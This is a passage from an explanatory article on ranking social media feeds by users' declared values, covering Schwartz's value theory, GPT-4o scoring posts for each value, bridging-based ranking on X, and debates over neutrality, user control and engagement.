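| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimates. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

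### Schwartz's circle of values

In both studies, the researchers chose one goal for everyone. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose from a much wider list. They took it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives and vary in importance from person to person. His current theory has 19 values in four overlapping groups:

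| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, equality, protecting nature |
| Conservation | Tradition, personal security, obeying rules |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who volunteers every weekend may be acting on both caring and equality, but has less time to pursue wealth. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that the circle is continuous, so researchers can divide it into a few broad values or many narrow ones. According to *Social values as arguments*, ratings from more than 70 nations support the arrangement.

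The conflicts between values are useful for ranking because the top of a feed has limited space, so a user who wants more posts about tradition will usually have to accept fewer about something else.

### From scores to a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, score every post for all 19 values. A score of 0 means that the post does not support the value, and 6 means that it expresses it strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1, to see less of it, and 1, to see more. The system then adds up the results:

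**Post's total = (weight for value 1 × score for value 1) + … + (weight for value 19 × score for value 19)**

Posts with higher totals appear first, and tied posts stay in X's original order. Each total is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms use to rank posts by engagement, with values in place of predicted likes and comments.

In this invented example, three posts each have a score for caring and a score for achievement, in that order. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick friend scores 6 and 0. A colleague's post thanking her team for an award scores 2 and 5. A runner's post about a personal best scores 0 and 4.

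| User's weights | Neighbours | Award | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring 1, achievement 0.75 | **6** | 5.75 | 3 |
| Caring 1, achievement 1 | 6 | **7** | 4 |
| Caring 0.25, achievement 1 | 1.5 | **5.5** | 4 |
| Caring 1, achievement −1 | **6** | −3 | −4 |

When caring has full weight, the award post ranks above the neighbours post once the weight on achievement passes 0.8. In the third row, the neighbours post ranks last, even though the user still wants to see some caring.

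The scale gives a score of 0 both to a post that mocks tradition and to one that has nothing to do with it, so a user who wants more respect for tradition cannot use that slider to rank mocking posts below unrelated ones.

### Whether people could recognise the values

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people would notice the difference in their own X feeds. The 141 participants, all in the United States, first answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then compared four pairs of unlabelled feeds. One feed in each pair showed the top 20 posts in X's order, and the other showed the top 20 ranked by a value the participant held strongly. Both drew on the same pool of about 270 posts.

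Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people got all four right, compared with about nine expected from guessing. Some values were much easier to spot than others. Accuracy was 90% for caring and 62% for independent action, but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

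The second experiment, in July 2025, let 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Overall, people recognised their own feed 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for those who changed one slider and 61.5% for those who changed more, with no significant further decline as the number of sliders rose.

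These results show that the sliders have an effect people can see, which any such system needs. They don't show that people prefer the new feeds or would keep using them, because each person took part in only one session. The comparison may also have been too easy. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the re-ranked feeds contained more of every value on average, including values that people had not particularly asked for, so some participants may have simply picked the feed with more earnest posts. Asking participants to choose between two feeds ranked by different values would be a stricter test.

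Those 47 people mostly set weights that resembled their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their feeds gained more posts about the welfare of others than about status or success. The new order had almost no relation to X's original order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this correlation that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because X had already chosen every post in the pool, so the correlation cannot show how the posts X left out would have ranked. Epstein and colleagues, who compared the posts that X promoted with users' own values, provide stronger support.

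### Posts that opponents both like

Another approach favours posts that get approval from people who usually disagree with each other, without specifying what the posts should express. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this ranking by "diverse approval", the most common form of "bridging-based ranking".

X already uses it for Community Notes, which are comments that users write to add context to misleading posts. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the system learns each rater's viewpoint from their past votes, without labels such as "liberal" or "conservative". In simplified form, it splits each rating into two parts:

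**Predicted rating = note's general appeal + (note's slant × rater's viewpoint)**

Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of 1 and the rest have −1, and positive ratings mean approval. A partisan note has a general appeal of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8, so the majority rates it 0.9 and the minority −0.7. A second note has a general appeal of 0.5 and a slant of 0.1, so the two sides rate it 0.6 and 0.4. The partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.58 to 0.56, because its supporters outnumber its opponents. X ranks notes by general appeal rather than average rating, which puts the second note far ahead.

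In June 2025, X began a pilot to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reports that X said the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post but might help to highlight posts in future.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary feeds. For 1,433 people, they replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and people spent significantly less time on X. The result is weak evidence about real cross-party approval, because the model only predicted what each side would like. A different ranking, which promoted compassionate and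 curious posts and demoted insults and outrage, significantly reduced hostility, by 0.042 standard deviations.

### Whether any ranking is neutral

People who object to these experiments may feel that a platform should stay out of values altogether. Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already contain values, but implicit ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. A platform has more posts than anyone will read, so some posts must come first.
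2. Posts differ in what they express and in who wrote them.
3. Any rule for ordering posts will therefore give some kinds of posts or authors more attention than others.
4. The platform could have used another rule, which would have favoured different ones.
5. Choosing a rule therefore means judging who should get attention, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

The third premise holds even for a chronological feed. It orders posts by time, regardless of their content, but this rewards frequent posting, and posting when readers are awake. Suppose someone follows 30 friends who each post once a day and a news site that posts 30 times a day. The site supplies half of the feed. If the person reads the latest 20 posts, about ten will come from the site and 20 of the friends will go unseen. By doubling its output, the site could take two-thirds of the feed.

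Choosing what to show at random also involves a value judgement. Drawing posts at random favours accounts that post often, while drawing accounts at random gives each one an equal chance, which implies that a hospital deserves the same attention as someone who spreads hoaxes.

This conclusion doesn't imply that every rule is equally biased, or that a platform should start promoting particular values. Users can easily understand a chronological feed, and a company cannot quietly adjust it to favour a political party. It may also be more pleasant than an engagement feed. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky in which chronological feeds showed people less contentious content while still giving them a positive experience. These are good reasons to choose a chronological feed, but they depend on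 the values of openness, fairness and civility.

### Who writes the list

Declaring values openly gives power to whoever writes the list. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use their method to force its values on people. The wording of the list matters too. To make Schwartz's terms easier to understand, the researchers showed users "personal growth" instead of "self-enhancement" and "selflessness" instead of "self-transcendence". Many people would probably turn up "personal growth" more readily than "self-enhancement", even though the same posts would appear.

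The list of anti-democratic attitudes is also open to dispute. It includes opposition to bipartisan cooperation, but a voter might have principled reasons for wanting their party to refuse a deal. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Jia stresses that the X experiment removed no posts, because of concerns about censorship. Still, few people will scroll far enough to see a post that an algorithm has moved well down the feed.

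Letting users set the weights answers much of this objection. No one has to accept a company's view of how much tradition or tolerance they should see, and users can change the weights later. But someone still chooses which values to list, defines them and sets the starting weights for people who never change them.

Users may also struggle to say what they want. Some participants given all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while some given fewer were frustrated by the limit. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people who write instructions for their own feeds often fail to foresee gaps and unusual cases. The researchers propose an interview that helps uncover these. Scoring posts one at a time with sliders also misses some of what people care about. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026)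 judged the balance of a whole feed, such as whether it contained a range of perspectives.

The deeper difficulty is that some of the benefits go to other people. If a less hostile feed makes someone kinder to their political opponents, the opponents gain, but the user may see only a duller feed. The people most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to turn hostility down. In the experiments by Jia and Piccardi, the researchers decided whether to reduce hostility in participants' feeds.

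User control could also narrow what people see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can mute a value, or adding broadly appealing posts that express opposing values. Either measure would return some control to whoever sets the limits.

### Errors and cultural blind spots

The method depends on the language model's scores. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters on 4,562 posts. Its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a typical individual rater. An error of one point can still change a feed. In the first row of the worked example, scoring the neighbours' post 5 for caring instead of 6 would put the award post first.

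A better model could avoid some of these errors, but it couldn't settle cases where people disagree about what a post expresses. A joke about a politician might seem tolerant to one reader and cruel to another. *VASTU* (2026) found that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities, where a phrase can mean different things to members and outsiders.

Evidence from more than 70 nations supports Schwartz's circle, but it is about how people rate their own values and doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise those values in posts from all of those countries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that popular models tend to reflect Western values, and that a fixed list may miss values specific to one culture. All their participants lived in the United States.

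### What a platform would lose or gain

Companies that sell attention will want to know how such rankings affect engagement. In the X experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out a loss of engagement. If the difference were real, a platform would lose about one like in six.

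Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), argues that the link between hostile posts and engagement gives platforms a powerful reason not to act. Data from Piccardi and colleagues only partly support this. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so a platform that replaced the hostile ones with moderate ones might lose little engagement.

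A company that ranks its feed by declared values might even gain in the long run. According to *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose and enjoy items that matched their actual preferences than items that matched their ideal ones. But recommendations based on their ideals left them more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. A company that judges a change by a few weeks of clicks would miss this benefit. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that engagement often decides what platforms launch, as with Facebook's limits on reshares.

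Some ranking by declared values can happen without the largest platforms. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Bluesky lets users subscribe to feeds designed by other people, and that Piccardi's team has released its code so that others can build their own rankings. However, the team's extension works only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. It can also move down only posts that X has already selected for the user.
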